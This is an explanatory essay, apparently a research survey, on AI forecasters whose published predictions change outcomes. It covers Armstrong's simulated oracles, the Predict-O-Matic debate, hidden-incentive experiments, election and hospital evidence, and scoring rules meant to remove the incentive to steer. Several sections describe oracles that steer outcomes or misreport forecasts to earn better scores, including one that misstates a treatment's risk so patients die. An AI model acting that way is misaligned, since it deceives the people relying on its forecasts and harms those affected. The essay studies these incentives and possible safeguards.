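| Tries 11 values | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| Tries 101 values | 2.5 | 0 |

The first oracle was not optimizing for influence over the world, but it still moved the world to a state where its own forecasts were poor. The third used its influence best and earned a perfect score by cheating. The second avoided cheating only because 2.5 wasn't on its list. A fourth, which learns only from rounds in which the world never receives its answer, avoids both problems. Armstrong drew the curve and placed the cheating point himself, so the percentages don't indicate how often real oracles would go wrong.

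### Averaging outcomes or copying the latest one

Armstrong adds in a footnote that if the curve were steeper at 4, the first oracle would behave chaotically instead of converging. This is true of an oracle that always announces the latest outcome, but not of one that averages all the outcomes so far.

Suppose the slope at 4 were −2 and there were no random variation. An oracle that copied the latest outcome and started 0.1 above 4 would next be 0.2 below it, then 0.4 above it, and so on. Suppose instead that an averaging oracle has already seen 100 outcomes and its average is 0.1 above 4. The next outcome is 0.2 below 4, but it is only one of 101, so the average falls to about 0.097 above 4 and keeps moving slowly towards 4.

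Copying the latest outcome therefore converges to a self-confirming prediction only if the slope there is between −1 and 1, as in Banach's condition. A running average converges whenever the slope is below 1, because a prediction that is too high then produces an outcome below it, and one that is too low produces an outcome above it. Under both methods, predictions move away from the self-confirming prediction at −2, where the slope is 2. A developer who retrains a model on all its past data resembles the averaging oracle, and can end up at a self-confirming prediction even where people react sharply against the forecast.

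Research on performative prediction distinguishes the goals these oracles pursue. A *performatively stable* prediction scores best against the outcomes it produced, with those outcomes held fixed. With squared error, a prediction is performatively stable exactly when it is self-confirming. Retraining can still move away from a performatively stable prediction, as it does from −2. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, repeated retraining usually finds a stable model quickly if the world reacts smoothly enough. Finding the performatively optimal model is usually much harder, because the developer has to explore how the world reacts to every model, not just the current one.

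This difficulty offers some protection. A system that only retrains on past outcomes may settle on a self-confirming prediction, but it doesn't search for the one that makes the world easiest to predict. To find that prediction, it must either experiment, like the oracles that tried many values, or model people well enough to predict their reactions.

### From nudges to manipulation

Armstrong thinks that an oracle could acquire this understanding gradually. Even ordinary forecasts change behaviour slightly, so some confirm themselves better than others. An oracle that learns from its scores comes to favour those, and learns how people respond as it does so. As its model of people improves, it can find forecasts with larger effects. Elaborate manipulation would then be a continuation of what it has always done.

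The early steps may be hard to learn because outcomes are noisy. In the charity example, an oracle comparing forecasts of 70% and 77% by trial and error would need to try each on roughly 50,000 appeals before the gain from exaggerating was twice its standard error. In the bank run example, trying each forecast on about 340 banks would be enough to show that announcing 100% works better than announcing 90%.

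Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, shows how much this kind of noise can disrupt training. He took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and replaced it with 100 with that probability and with 0 otherwise. He then trained a small language model on these random values. In one run it did nearly as well as a model trained on the real answers, but in another its performance was closer to that of a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

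Gradual learning also needs small rewards along the way. An owner who ignores every profit forecast between £20,000 and £2 million gives an oracle nothing to learn from in that range. The oracle would have to forecast £0 by accident, or predict his response to that forecast from what it knows about other owners.

A plain sequence predictor raises a more basic doubt. If it has only ever continued records of past events, none of its training examples shows its own answer affecting anything, so nothing has taught it to exploit that effect. *Joint Scoring Rules* accepts that nobody may intend a model to learn from the effect of its predictions, but describes four ways in which it could still come to exploit them:

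- The model searches through possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Something other than the usual training method selects among models, such as competition between companies.
- A model trained only on historical data carries its habit of scoring well into a situation where it knows that it can influence the outcome.
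- Developers create powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error.

The third possibility directly answers the doubt about sequence predictors. It is also the hardest to assess, because we can't tell from historical data which habit a model has learned. A model that reports its honest estimate and one that picks whatever answer will score best give the same answers until people start acting on them.

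Historical data also contains self-confirming forecasts. It includes polls, analysts' ratings and central bank projections, along with what people did after reading them. A predictor could learn from this data how the public responds to a trusted forecast, even if none of its own forecasts had been published.

### Predicting a predictor that is always right

Since Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which features a general-purpose prediction machine, AI safety researchers have argued about whether a system is safe from making self-confirming predictions if it has no model of itself. In the story, an engineer reasons that the machine's answer and the observation it expects are not really separate, so the probability of an event given that the machine predicts it is the probability of the event given itself, which must be one.

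John_Maxwell (2019) disagrees in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, arguing that the machine cannot know what it will predict while it is still working that out. Its world model may include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions, but the machine treats it like any other object, much as a student of neuroscience has no special access to their own brain. He offered a prize for explaining what could go wrong with such a system.

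In the replies, evhub argued that a system that has to model itself would store its prediction method twice, once as the procedure it runs and once as a fact about the world, unless training merged the two copies. Training should merge them, evhub argued, because machine learning favours simple models. John_Maxwell answered that training data is usually not about the model, and that a system does not automatically know its own code.

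Lukas Finnveden thought that whether a model learns to make self-confirming predictions depends on how developers train it. If a model's predictions affect the data used to score them, a model that happens to find self-confirming predictions will score well, and training will favour it. He agreed that a model probably won't learn to make such predictions if developers train it only on data it can't affect and then stop training.

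Demski gave an example that doesn't require the machine to search for self-confirming predictions. Someone often asks the machine what they are going to do, and often does what it predicts. This makes them a little more predictable, the machine learns the new pattern, and their behaviour becomes more regular still. Together, the person and the machine perform a kind of optimisation that neither performs alone. If the machine can foresee part of this process, it will skip ahead and predict where the process is going.

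John_Maxwell then described a problem with his own proposal in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. A machine with no special model of itself may still model the world as containing a predictor whose forecasts always come true. Suppose it drafts a story about the future in which this predictor announces X, then predicts that people would react by bringing about something else, X′. Because the predictor in its model is always right, the machine changes the announcement to X′, predicts how people would react to that, and repeats the process until the announcement matches the outcome.

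The traffic app made the same corrections from one announcement to the next, but here they happen inside the machine before it announces anything. The corrections may never settle, as in the version of the Anna example where her chances alternate between 30% and 70%. John_Maxwell himself came to doubt that the process would always work, because changing the announcement to fit the outcome may make the rest of the story less plausible.

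He describes another method that doesn't require the corrections to converge. Suppose the machine starts with a million possible stories, each with a different announcement, and repeatedly discards the least plausible. Stories in which the infallible predictor is wrong are implausible, so the machine discards them, leaving only those in which the announcement comes true. Nothing in this procedure rewards steering, but the machine still predicts a self-confirming announcement because the predictor's record makes an error implausible.

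The predictor in the story could be the machine itself or a rival, so removing the machine's knowledge of itself would not solve the problem. Two machines that know nothing about themselves could lead each other to a self-confirming prediction if each learned what the other had forecast. An operator could also reach one with a single machine by asking the same question repeatedly, with updated data each time, until the answer stopped changing.

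The problem can also arise when a machine simulates itself. The simulated copy simulates another copy, and so on, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy just above it predicts what will happen if no forecast is given, the next one predicts how people will react to that prediction, and each copy above that corrects for the reaction to the prediction below it.

All these arguments describe what particular designs might do, and neither post tested them on a trained system. The idea of a machine revising a prediction until it is consistent also fits some prediction methods better than others.

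### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments on a related problem. A learner may improve its score by changing the data it will face later, for instance by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call this incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and they tested whether changing the training method could reveal it.

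In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error each time, so this strategy reduces total error whenever it removes more variance than that. Ordinary training almost never found the strategy, because each update used only the current error.

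The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to make the false prediction makes smaller errors later, so it is more likely to be kept and copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the false prediction, even though neither the measure of error nor the ordinary training step had changed.

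In another test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues designed the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have defected. Population-based training often made it cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also led to cooperation in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. The learner tended to repeat its previous move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated the round before. Q-learning attributed that benefit to the current move.

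Another experiment simulated a news service that predicted which articles people would click on. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. This suggests that only fairly accurate predictors learn to respond to the incentive to change their readers.

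Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the two small tests but didn't work well for the news service. The models were tiny, the worlds were artificial, and the researchers built the shifting interests into the simulation. But the experiments show that a developer can't rule out steering by checking only what the innermost training step rewards. A company that runs several forecasting models and keeps the one with the best record on published forecasts is also selecting among learners.

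### How developers train forecasting models now

Developers now train language models to forecast real events. They mostly use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. Such a model could learn from its rewards to influence events only if its answers could have affected the outcomes it was scored on.

In most of the recent work on training predictors, the predictions couldn't affect the outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, along with news articles published before each prediction date. The models' bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, made a profit, but the bets were simulated and so moved no prices.

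*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for its own evidence. It used 1,028 resolved Polymarket events and asked for forecasts as of several earlier dates, restricting each search to articles available by that date. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with more than 2,100 resolved questions. Its model slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, on 265 test questions. In both cases the events had happened before training began, so the model's forecasts could not affect them.

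Levy's main experiment used questions that were still open, but he scored the model against the current market price rather than the eventual result, to avoid the noise of single outcomes. The model learned to match what traders believed, including any beliefs they had about the effects of forecasts.

Only the training system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores answers against events that had not yet happened when the model gave them. Every evening at 20:00, the system gives the model a batch of questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. It stores the answers, looks up the outcomes at 20:30 the following evening, and updates the model. An answer could affect the outcome, but only if it reached people during that day, and even then they could do little to change an outcome like the temperature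 in Dallas.

How these systems compare answers also matters. *Future-as-Label* (2026), for example, generates four forecasts for each event, scores them all against the same outcome, and rewards each by how far it beats the group's average. Suppose a developer used this method with squared error on live questions and published one of the forecasts. The variance of the outcome would be the same for every forecast in the group, so subtracting the average would cancel it out.

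In the charity example, publishing 77% raises the chance of success to about 71%. A forecast of 70% in the same group would then score better than the published one, because it is closer to 71%. Repeated training would tend to bring the forecasts back towards the correct answer of 70%, removing the reward for exaggeration. This works because people follow the forecast only weakly. With a slope above one half, the published forecast could move the outcome closer to itself than to the other forecasts, and so score best.

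Ye and colleagues assume in their analysis of this method that the forecasts in a group are independent of the outcome. This is reasonable for resolved questions, but it would fail if people acted on the model's forecasts. They also reward each forecast only for its own score, even when the model carries notes from one date to the next, so training doesn't directly reward the model for making later forecasts easier.

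So the rewards in these resolved-question systems could not have taught the models to steer outcomes. A model could still work out how to do so after release, from what it knows about how people respond to forecasts. And if traders or voters start to rely on published AI forecasts, this year's models will influence how some of next year's questions resolve. A developer who trains the next model on those questions will be using outcomes that earlier models helped to produce, much as the first oracle in Armstrong's simulation learned from outcomes it had caused itself.

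## How strongly published predictions change outcomes in practice

The slope of the reaction largely determines how far a correct prediction can be from the baseline. Measuring that slope requires different predictions about similar events, which real elections rarely provide. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to show whether forecasters are any good. Showing that a forecast changed the result is even harder, because nobody can rerun the election with a different forecast.

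### Election forecasts and turnout

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly varied the forecasts people saw in a voting game. The 1,171 players, recruited online, played five rounds. Each started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw an invented forecast of their team's vote share and its probability of winning.

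Players voted less as the forecast probability moved away from 50%. Compared with a forecast of 50%, a forecast of 70% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a forecast of 90% lowered it by 6.9. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect. A $1 vote paid off only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, so the players were not simply maximising their winnings. They seem to have considered more loosely whether their vote might matter.

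Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on which side was ahead. So if everyone sees the forecast, turnout falls on both sides and the winner may not change. The forecast is self-defeating only if it reaches more of the favourite's supporters than the opponent's. Westwood and colleagues think this may have happened in 2016, when forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton and the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences.

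A rough calculation shows how much the difference in audience matters. Suppose two candidates have the same number of supporters, 60% of whom normally vote, and a forecast gives one candidate an 87% chance of winning. At the rate measured in the game, turnout falls by 6.3 points among people who see the forecast. If 60% of the favourite's supporters and 50% of the rival's see it, the favourite's expected vote share falls from 50% to about 49.7%, so the favourite loses by about 0.55 points. For comparison, Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7 in 2016.

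The slope for the probability of winning is steeper than the small shift in vote share suggests, because in a close race a small change in votes produces a larger change in the odds. In the hypothetical polls that Westwood and colleagues used for another experiment, a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. On the same curve, a 49.7% share gives a chance of about 47.5%. An 87% forecast, 37 points above even odds, therefore lowers the true chance by about 2.5 points, an average slope of about −0.07. If only the favourite's supporters saw the forecast, the chance would fall to about 27%, an average slope of about −0.6.

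Both slopes are based on invented audiences and on a game without parties, civic duty or queues at polling stations. Survey data suggest an effect in the same direction but are weaker evidence of causation. Americans who expected one presidential candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may also have differed from other Americans in ways that affected turnout.

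People also react differently depending on how a forecast is presented. In the other experiment, 4,151 members of a survey panel read about a hypothetical Senate race. When the forecast gave a candidate 55% of the vote, respondents expected that candidate to get 56.5% on average. When it expressed the same lead as an 87% chance of winning, they expected 64.6% of the vote. A reaction function for elections therefore has to include both the number and how the forecaster presents it.

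### Prices after a mistaken forecast

Markets can react to a forecast within minutes. At about 8:15 p.m. on the night of the 2018 midterm elections, the live model of FiveThirtyEight, an election-forecasting website, wrongly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, based on partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds of a Republican win on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50%. Yields on US government bonds also rose briefly by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, apparently because investors expected higher inflation under a Republican House. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method, and the Republicans lost the House.

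The 60% was wrong as a forecast of the election, and it came too late to influence most voters. But if FiveThirtyEight had been forecasting PredictIt's odds, its mistaken forecast would have been partly self-confirming. This is only one episode, and the traders may have been misled by the same early vote counts. Financial experts thought random noise was an unlikely explanation because little else was happening in the United States at the time, but their reasoning doesn't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the counts.

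### A prognosis that stays accurate while patients die

Doctors often apply a fixed rule to a forecast, such as treating everyone whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold. A forecast used this way can cause serious harm without losing accuracy, according to van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They support this with mathematical proof and simulation, but no patient data.

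In one example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, reasoning that the side effects are easier to justify for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped most.

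Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have each kind of tumour. With slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 60% and 40%. Under the new rule, 100 more patients die within six months. (These numbers are illustrative, but they satisfy the conditions of the proof.)

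A common measure of accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 after the hospital adopts the model, because withdrawing treatment makes the patients with the worse prognosis do even worse, and the two groups become easier to tell apart.

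Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment. Such a model need not satisfy f(p) = p. In their example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do after deployment, so the prediction is not a fixed point even though the AUC has risen.

If the hospital then retrains the model on its new records, the model will predict 20% survival. The hospital will continue to withhold treatment, and 20% of these patients will survive. Suppose the hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival exceeds 50%. Any forecast up to 50% then leads to 20% survival, and any higher forecast leads to 40%. The only correct forecast is therefore 20%, although 40% would have survived if the hospital had never used the model. Small changes to the forecast would not reveal the problem, as with the owner who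 ignored ordinary profit forecasts.

Checking calibration would expose the original model, because 20% survival is far from the predicted 40%. But the retrained model would pass, since its training data already reflect the harmful rule. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on past data and after deployment, then deploying it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. They note that many people recommend updating models when performance changes, which would hide the harm here.

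A model's accuracy can also fall because people used its predictions well. Suppose doctors start giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, the high-risk group's rate of heart attacks moves closer to the low-risk group's, and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though it was helping doctors save lives.

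The meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom the doctors treated before and whom they treat now. With two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, van Amsterdam and colleagues find the following pattern:

| New policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
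| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. In the simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the two groups' responses to treatment did not differ greatly. The simulations do not show how often such harm occurs in practice, because real hospitals have more than two kinds of patients and rarely treat everyone alike. But some prognostic scores do have the same purpose. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating patients they expect to die soon anyway.

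Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This would measure the effect of having the forecast, which accuracy scores cannot measure.

Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, an example that Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss. Like hospitals that use warning models, these districts hope that acting on their forecasts will prevent the predicted outcomes.

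### How good AI forecasters have become

AI forecasters were still behind the best humans at the start of 2026. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on the Institute's own benchmark. The best system came from a company called Cassi AI. A statistical test found no significant difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). This doesn't prove that they are equal, and the comparison depends on extrapolation because the Institute last collected superforecasters'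 predictions in 2024.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but it also raises a problem that matters for self-confirming predictions, which is that an AI can look very accurate by repeating what traders already believe. In an earlier Institute study, forecasts by the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

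In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they were given. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them did worse than those prices on market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, none clearly beat the prices. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't either, so beating the market price is a demanding standard.

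On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The contest lasted four months, so it didn't test long-range forecasts, and its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters still led individual bots on FutureEval.

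The best AIs are roughly as good as very good human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. They seem weaker at conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AIs did significantly worse on these. Experts at the Institute thought that AIs had improved but still trailed top superforecasters. An oracle searching for a self-confirming answer has to predict what would happen if it gave each candidate answer, so weakness at conditional questions would make deliberate steering harder. An AI's forecasts could still change events by accident.

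### Who reads AI forecasts

The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Buyers of AI forecasts include hedge funds, and the British start-up Mantic has worked for the British government and a large American company, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* in The Straits Times. So far, AI forecasts have a much narrower audience than election forecasts had in 2016. Westwood and colleagues estimate that forecasting websites had about half as much traffic as the *New York Times* on the day before that year's vote.

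AI forecasts also reach markets through bets. One developer behind the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the developer did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits. Buying underpriced bets tends to push their price towards the buyer's forecast, so these trades probably changed the market's predictions, which is different from changing the events themselves.

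Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told The Straits Times that AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because customers use it when trading. This is a founder's impression of his own industry rather than a documented case of an AI forecast changing the outcome it predicted. ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup could not reveal such a case, because they compare forecasts with actual outcomes without estimating what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecasts.

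### What a trusted oracle might change

The election experiments suggest that the slope is usually small and negative when a forecast reaches both sides. The medical example has a slope of zero almost everywhere and a jump at the threshold. Neither slope is close to 1, but a slope near 1 is plausible where people's beliefs largely determine the outcome, as they do with prices.

Suppose traders move a price 90% of the way from its baseline to an AI's forecast, and the AI bases its next forecast on the new price. If the first forecast is 10 points too high, the price ends up 9 points too high. The forecast misses the price by only one point, so it looks accurate. If this continues, the original error takes about seven rounds to halve. Some AI forecasters already base their forecasts partly on market prices. In a *Financial Times* test that Good Judgment describes, an AI matched the market's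 forecasts of US interest-rate decisions while relying heavily on trackers of market prices.

People might also react more strongly to an oracle they trusted than they do to today's forecasts. In the hypothetical Senate race, people who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at 69.9% on average, which is only a little more than half as far from even odds as the forecast was. If turnout depends on what people believe, complete trust might nearly double the effect, although the players in the voting game may have trusted their forecasts more than the survey panel did.

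Exit polls come closer to what a trusted oracle would provide, because they are based on votes already cast. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that found turnout was 12 percentage points lower in French overseas territories that voted after the release of exit polls. At the rate measured in their own game, even a forecast of certain victory would lower turnout by only 8.5 points. The settings differ in many ways, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the game exaggerates people's response to conclusive information.

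Rival forecasts may dilute each other's influence. In 2016, forecasts of Clinton's chance of winning ranged from 70% to 99%. AI forecasts might differ less. When Alexander asked two companies' systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, he got 7% and 8.8%. If thousands of people privately ask similar systems the same question, they may all act on nearly the same number, much as if somebody had published it.

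If people trusted predictions more, they would react to them more strongly, whether their reaction makes the prediction more or less likely to come true. Traders might follow a forecast more closely, while more voters might stay at home out of complacency. It is also unclear how much people will trust these predictions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that working out how to use forecasts in decisions may be harder than making them accurate.

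Alexander expects people to accept a precise probability more readily from an AI than from a human expert, but he did not accept one himself. He asked the same two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. His movement had just put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. If he and the other supporters had believed the forecasts and given up, the treaty would have become less likely.

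## Scoring rules meant to remove the incentive

An oracle that maximises the quadratic score overstates the charity appeal's chance of success by more than five points. The designers choose the scoring rule, so they could look for one that gives the correct answer the highest score.

### An exponential score for yes/no questions

For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that designers who know a limit on the slope of the reaction can find a proper score that keeps the error of the best-scoring forecast below any level they choose. If the slope is always below 1, the designers can also bring that forecast as close as they like to the only correct answer.

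The proof builds on the earlier limit, in which the error is at most the slope times the steepness of a curve divided by its curvature. (The curve shows the expected score of a correct forecast at each probability.) Multiplying every score by ten would not help, because it would raise the steepness and the curvature equally. But the exponential curve e^(Kp) has a steepness of Ke^(Kp) and a curvature of K²e^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K everywhere, and a large K makes it tiny. The corresponding score for a forecast p is

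e^(Kp) × (1 + K(y − p)),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The oracle then overstates the true probability by the slope divided by K, unless its best forecast is 0% or 100%. The table applies this score to the charity example, where the slope is 0.2 and the correct forecast is 70%.

| K | Error | Best-scoring forecast | Cost of a small misreport when the truth is 2/3, relative to 1/2 |
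|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 points | 76.3% | 2 times |
| 20 | 1 point | 71.3% | 28 times |
| 40 | 0.5 points | 70.6% | about 790 times |
| 200 | 0.1 points | 70.1% | about 300 trillion times |

The last column shows how many times more the designers have to make accuracy matter at one ordinary probability than at another. To keep the error down to 0.1 points, the factor has to be 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way may forecast much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3, and that nobody could realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2.

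Theorem 6 shows that every proper score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary enormously. The variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks or as the permitted slope rises. It occurs even among probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, so the designers can't confine it to near-certain forecasts.

They also have to guess the slope in advance. If they set K to 20 because they expect a slope of at most 0.2, but the slope of people's reaction turns out to be 0.8, the error can reach four points instead of one.

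Even when the score works as intended, it favours one end of the range when several answers are correct. In the bank example, with K = 200, the oracle announces about 90.8%, which makes a run about 90.5% likely. The forecast is very accurate, but the bank could have avoided the disaster. If the designers reversed the score by using e^(−Kp), the oracle would announce about 9.7%, and the chance of a run would be about 9.9%. The designers therefore have to decide which outcome they prefer and choose the score that favours it.

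The method fails with three or more outcomes. No proper score can rule out some amount of error, whatever the limit on the slope (Theorem 7). When reactions are weak, this error shrinks no faster than the slope.

With three possible outcomes, a misreport in one direction can move the outcome in another. Overstating one candidate's chances in a three-way election might draw votes from the second candidate to the third. The penalty for misreporting in any direction therefore has to be large compared with what the oracle could gain by moving the outcome. A scoring rule built from an exponential curve achieves this for two outcomes, where the possible forecasts form a line. Forecasts over three outcomes form a triangle, and no curved surface achieves it across the whole triangle. Splitting the election into three yes/no questions doesn't help if one oracle earns the sum of the three scores, because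 it could misreport one candidate's chances to make another candidate's result easier to predict.

### Asking what would happen under each option

A forecast changes an outcome through what people do after reading it. *Joint Scoring Rules* therefore considers asking for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. The company owner could ask what profit he would make if he carried on and what profit he would make if he closed. The answer "£100,000 if you carry on" stays correct however he reacts, as long as nobody else responds to the forecast.

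But the oracle can still steer him by lying about one of the options, as it did with the manager and the two plans. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, which leaves the risk at 90%. An oracle that maximises its score announces exactly 70%, the highest forecast that does not trigger extra care, and 90% of these patients die.

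Suppose the hospital instead asks for both risks and picks whichever option has the lower one. If the oracle answers honestly, these patients get extra care, and its expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it claims that 95% would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds that care, and 70 more of every 100 patients die. The oracle's forecast of 90% without care is then correct, and its expected squared error falls to 0.09.

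Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no *symmetric* score can prevent this when there is one adviser and the chooser always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so the adviser gets no extra reward when a patient lives rather than dies.

The hospital could give up symmetry and reward the adviser for each survivor. In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied schemes like this, in which the adviser recommends an option and earns a reward proportional to how good the result is. This suits a hospital, where survival is easy to measure. For many other questions, the designers would have to specify what they value, which oracles were supposed to make unnecessary. The adviser would also gain by influencing how people judge the result.

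Another remedy keeps the score symmetric but makes the choice partly random. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that an adviser will report honestly if every option has some chance of being taken and the score is divided by that chance. Suppose the hospital gives 99% of patients the option that looks better and 1% the other. It multiplies the rare option's score by 100 to offset its rarity, so each forecast counts equally on average, whichever option looks better. Honest forecasts have a total expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Claiming 95% for extra care raises the total to about 0.81.

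Out of 1,000 patients, ten would miss the extra care and about seven of them would die as a result. A smaller chance would harm fewer people, but if it were one in a million, the hospital would need about a million cases to test the neglected option once. People also can't credibly promise even a small chance of taking an option they expect to be catastrophic, so an adviser could safely lie about such options.

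*Decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, have the same weakness. Traders bet on what will happen under each option, and the organisers use the prices to choose. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that the markets for rejected options become void, so trades in them have no financial consequences. A trader who pushes down an option's price until the organisers reject it therefore loses nothing on those trades.

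### Scoring two predictors against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson shows that adding a second predictor can get around Othman and Sandholm's result. Both predictors forecast the outcome of every option. After the chooser acts, each receives its own score for the option taken minus the other's score. These net scores always add up to zero, so the predictors are playing a *zero-sum game*.

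With squared error, suppose the event has probability q under the option taken, and the predictors forecast p₁ and p₂. The first predictor's expected result is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The variance q(1 − q) adds equally to both predictors' errors, so the subtraction cancels it. A predictor no longer gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable option, because its rival benefits just as much. Nor does either predictor gain by making the outcome less predictable.

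This alone would not stop both predictors from giving the same false forecast, so Hudson pairs the score with a rule for choosing. For each option, the chooser uses the more favourable forecast, and it takes the option that looks best. Suppose both predictors forecast that 95% of patients would die with extra care. If one switches to the honest forecast of 20%, the hospital uses that forecast and gives the care. The honest predictor gains 0.75², or about 0.56, and its rival loses the same amount.

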